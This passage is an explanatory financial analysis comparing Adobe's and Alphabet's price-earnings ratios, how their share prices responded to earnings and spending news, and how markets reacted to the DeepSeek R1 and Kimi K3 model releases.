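GAAP earnings follow standard American accounting rules, while Adobe's non-GAAP figure leaves out share-based pay and some smaller costs. In the second quarter of fiscal 2026, share-based pay was $556 million, nearly four-fifths of the costs Adobe left out of its non-GAAP operating profit. It is a real cost to shareholders because giving staff new shares shrinks everyone else's stake unless Adobe spends cash to buy shares back. The GAAP ratio of 14.1 is therefore the fairer measure.

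Headlines tend to use non-GAAP earnings, the more flattering measure. Scott (2026), in *Adobe (NASDAQ*, put Adobe at 9 times forward earnings (forecast profit), which would imply a life of 24 years if earnings stayed flat. Mixing the two measures can also make a good quarter look bad. OpenCapital (2026) lists Adobe's June results as missing the forecast by $1.58 a share because it compares GAAP earnings of $4.25 with a forecast of $5.83 that analysts had evidently made on the non-GAAP measure. Adobe's non-GAAP earnings were $5.96, which beat the forecast.

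Alphabet's reported earnings already deduct share-based pay, but they include changes in the value of its stakes in other companies, such as Anthropic. Losses on these stakes cut its profit by $8.7 billion, or 55 cents a share, in the third quarter of 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). A year earlier, Alphabet reported a $12.8 billion gain in other income, mostly from such stakes, and also paid the European fine (Alphabet, 2025). Reported earnings per share fell by 26% between the two quarters. Without the investment results and the fine, they would have risen by roughly 14%, assuming the gain was taxed at the same rate as the loss.

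Investment gains can also make the shares look cheap. *Alphabet zum 21er-KGV* (2026) ("Alphabet at a price-earnings ratio of 21") called the company a bargain on the day of the October fall. But FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*, an automated summary of company results, shows second-quarter earnings at more than three times the forecast, with revenue up 24%. A gap that large must have come mainly from investments, and it stays in the yearly earnings total until mid-2027. A ratio of about 27 is a better guide to the underlying business.

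On comparable measures, investors were paying about 27 times earnings for Alphabet and 14 for Adobe. Adobe's earnings per share rose by about 12% over the year to August 2026. Its lower ratio suggests that investors doubt this growth will last, though it doesn't imply that the business is about to collapse.

Adobe's share price is consistent with two different expectations. Investors could expect its earnings growth to slow to 3% a year and continue forever. Or they could expect earnings to keep growing at 10% a year for T years and then end altogether. Because 10% is also the discount rate, r, each year's profit would be worth the same today, and the price-earnings ratio would be T / (1 + r). A ratio of 14.1 would then cover about 15 years of earnings. The same share price could therefore describe a mature product that lasts or one that a rival eventually replaces.

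Both formulas also treat earnings as cash that shareholders could take out. This assumption suits Adobe, which generated $2.17 billion in cash from operations in the second quarter and spent only $58 million on property and equipment. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative, so its shareholders are relying on this year's spending to produce profits later.

### How investors changed their minds

In spring 2025, many investors thought Google was losing the AI race. On 7 May, shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 7% after Apple executive Eddy Cue testified in Google's antitrust case that searches in Safari had declined for the first time. That left the shares at about $151, or 17 times earnings per share over the previous year.

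The shares then recovered quickly. They jumped by about 9% in September 2025, the day after Judge Mehta declined to make Google sell Chrome. They rose again in October on strong cloud and AI demand, even though Alphabet said its capital spending would be higher than expected, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Rises on Sales Beat Fueled by Google Cloud Unit Growth* (2025). By 28 October 2026 they were at about $325, more than double the May 2025 price.

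By then, investors had become less tolerant of spending. Alphabet's shares fell 6.9% after its July 2026 results, when it raised its planned capital spending for the year from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. They fell another 12.64% on 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). By 20 November they were about 30% below their record high (*Alphabet nach 30-%-Korrektur* ["Alphabet after a 30% correction"], 2026).

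Adobe's shares, by contrast, fell while its earnings grew. They traded at $350.77 in September 2025, down 40% in twelve months, AP reported. A year later they had fallen another 28%. The quarterly earnings in Adobe's investor datasheet total $16.05 a share for the four quarters to August 2025, which gives a price-earnings ratio of 21.9 that September. By September 2026 the ratio had fallen to 14.1. At a 10% discount rate, the implied permanent growth rate fell from 5.4% to 2.9%.

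Part of that decline reflected a broader fall in software shares. In early February 2026, shares in software and data companies fell sharply after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude Cowork agent do legal, sales and finance work. Investors worried that such agents would lead companies to buy fewer software licenses. An industry-wide fall is weak evidence about Photoshop in particular, since traders often sell shares across a sector before distinguishing between companies.

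Most of the fall in Adobe's share price seems to have come before its June decision to promote free plans. Between March and May 2026, the company spent $2.1 billion buying back about 8.5 million shares, or roughly $248 each. This only approximates the market price, because payment and delivery can fall in different quarters, but it is slightly below the September price.

Adobe's shares fell after the June results, although non-GAAP earnings per share had risen by 18%. In September, TMTPost's *Adobe第三财季营收、利润双双超预期，AI产品ARR增150%，Q4指引略逊于预期* (2026) ("Adobe's third-quarter revenue and profit beat expectations, AI product ARR up 150%, Q4 guidance slightly below") reported another drop of more than 2% after hours. The midpoint of Adobe's revenue forecast for the next quarter was $6.825 billion, below the $6.85 billion analysts had expected. Holloway (2026), in *Adobe posts record Q3 revenue, but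 CEO exit clouds outlook*, also blamed the change of chief executive and noted that the shares soon recovered some of the loss.

### Half a trillion dollars in a day

The October fall in Alphabet's shares cut its market value by about $500 billion. Total revenue had missed analysts' forecast by only $0.4 billion, and slower search growth had cost Google about $2.8 billion in the quarter.

The growth formula shows how such a small disappointment can have a large effect. With underlying earnings of $10.68 a share, a price of $325 implies permanent growth of 6.7%, and a price of $284 implies 6.2%, so investors only had to lower their forecast of long-run growth by half a percentage point. One quarter of slower search growth could easily do that if it made them think AI Mode would keep earning less.

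But it is unclear from the price which piece of news caused the fall. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) attributed it to AI search, while EconoTimes put spending in its headline. Alphabet had also missed earnings forecasts and said capital spending would "increase significantly" in 2027. David Wagner, a fund manager quoted by Huamani, said "investors need to see Search accelerating, not decelerating", which supports TechSpot's explanation, but he is only one investor.

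### Testing exposure with AI releases

Economists use event studies to try to isolate the effect of one piece of news on a share price. They measure how the share moves in the few days around the news, then subtract the movement expected from the overall market to get the abnormal return. If a share normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and the market falls by 3%, the expected fall is 3.6%. A fall of 6.5% would then be an abnormal return of −2.9%. For Alphabet's July results, when the shares fell 6.9%, FN2 puts the abnormal return at −5.7%.

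Share price moves after the release of a capable new AI model show which companies investors expect to suffer when models become easier to get. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares two Chinese models that anyone can download. DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025 at $2.19 per million output tokens, when OpenAI charged $60 for a comparable model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was much closer in price to its American rivals. Running a standard set of tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

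Taboga measures the change from the closing price on the first day of each period to the closing price on the last:

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

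DeepSeek's low costs made investors doubt that the world would need so many chips, so Nvidia's shares fell most. Kimi K3 mainly added another good supplier of models, and the largest share price falls were at Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese laboratories that depend on selling models. Alibaba also develops models but has a huge shopping and cloud business, and its shares barely moved. Taboga concludes that complementary assets protect a company when models become commodities, which is Teece's argument applied to share prices.

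Alphabet doesn't fit that conclusion very well. It has more complementary assets than almost any other company, yet its shares fell by more than twice as much as the Nasdaq 100 in July 2026. They also fell further than futures linked to OpenAI (−5.0%) and Anthropic (−1.8%), two companies with fewer such assets, although those futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges where prices may be unreliable. Alphabet's shares possibly fell further because it sells access to its models and owns part of Anthropic, so a new supplier can hurt it without taking users from Google Search.

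The figures are also price changes not adjusted for market movements. Both periods were during an earnings season, and the second coincided with a fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore doesn't claim that the releases caused the falls, or even that the falls set an upper limit on the releases' effect.

The comparison leaves out Adobe, which would have been an informative case. Cheaper models should cut Adobe's costs, but they also cut the costs of every rival design program. An abnormal rise in Adobe's shares after the release of cheaper models would suggest that investors expected Adobe's own savings to help it more than its rivals' savings would hurt it.

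### One price for several businesses

Alphabet's shares also cover Google Cloud, YouTube and the driverless taxi company Waymo. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. At $283.82 a share, Alphabet was worth about $3.5 trillion. Google Cloud's latest quarterly profit, multiplied by four and taxed at an assumed 20%, is about $36 billion a year, which leaves about $96 billion for everything else:

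| If investors value Cloud at | Cloud is worth | Ratio for the rest of Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times earnings | $1.1 trillion | 25 |
| 50 times earnings | $1.8 trillion | 18 |
| 71 times earnings | $2.5 trillion | 10 |

Cloud revenue had doubled in a year, so valuing Cloud at 50 times its earnings isn't absurd. At that ratio, the rest of Alphabet would look only moderately more durable than Adobe. Investors would have to value Cloud at more than 70 times its earnings before the rest of Alphabet had a ratio of 10, which implies that earnings stay flat forever. The creative applications bring in less than half of Adobe's revenue, so its share price is also an imperfect measure of their durability, though the problem is smaller than Alphabet's.

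The discount rate, which is the return investors require, matters just as much, and nobody can observe it. If investors required 8% from Adobe instead of 10%, its ratio of 14.1 would imply growth of only 0.9% a year. The required return usually rises with interest rates, and share prices then fall even if expectations for the products haven't changed. Investors may also require a higher return from Adobe than from Alphabet because they are less sure how AI will affect it. Adobe's low ratio could then reflect uncertainty more than an expectation of decline.

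The forecast in a share price can be badly wrong. Nvidia lost 17% of its value over DeepSeek in January 2025, but its quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion that spring to $82 billion a year later. Alphabet's share price in May 2025 suggested that Google Search was in trouble, but search revenue growth reached 19% within a year.
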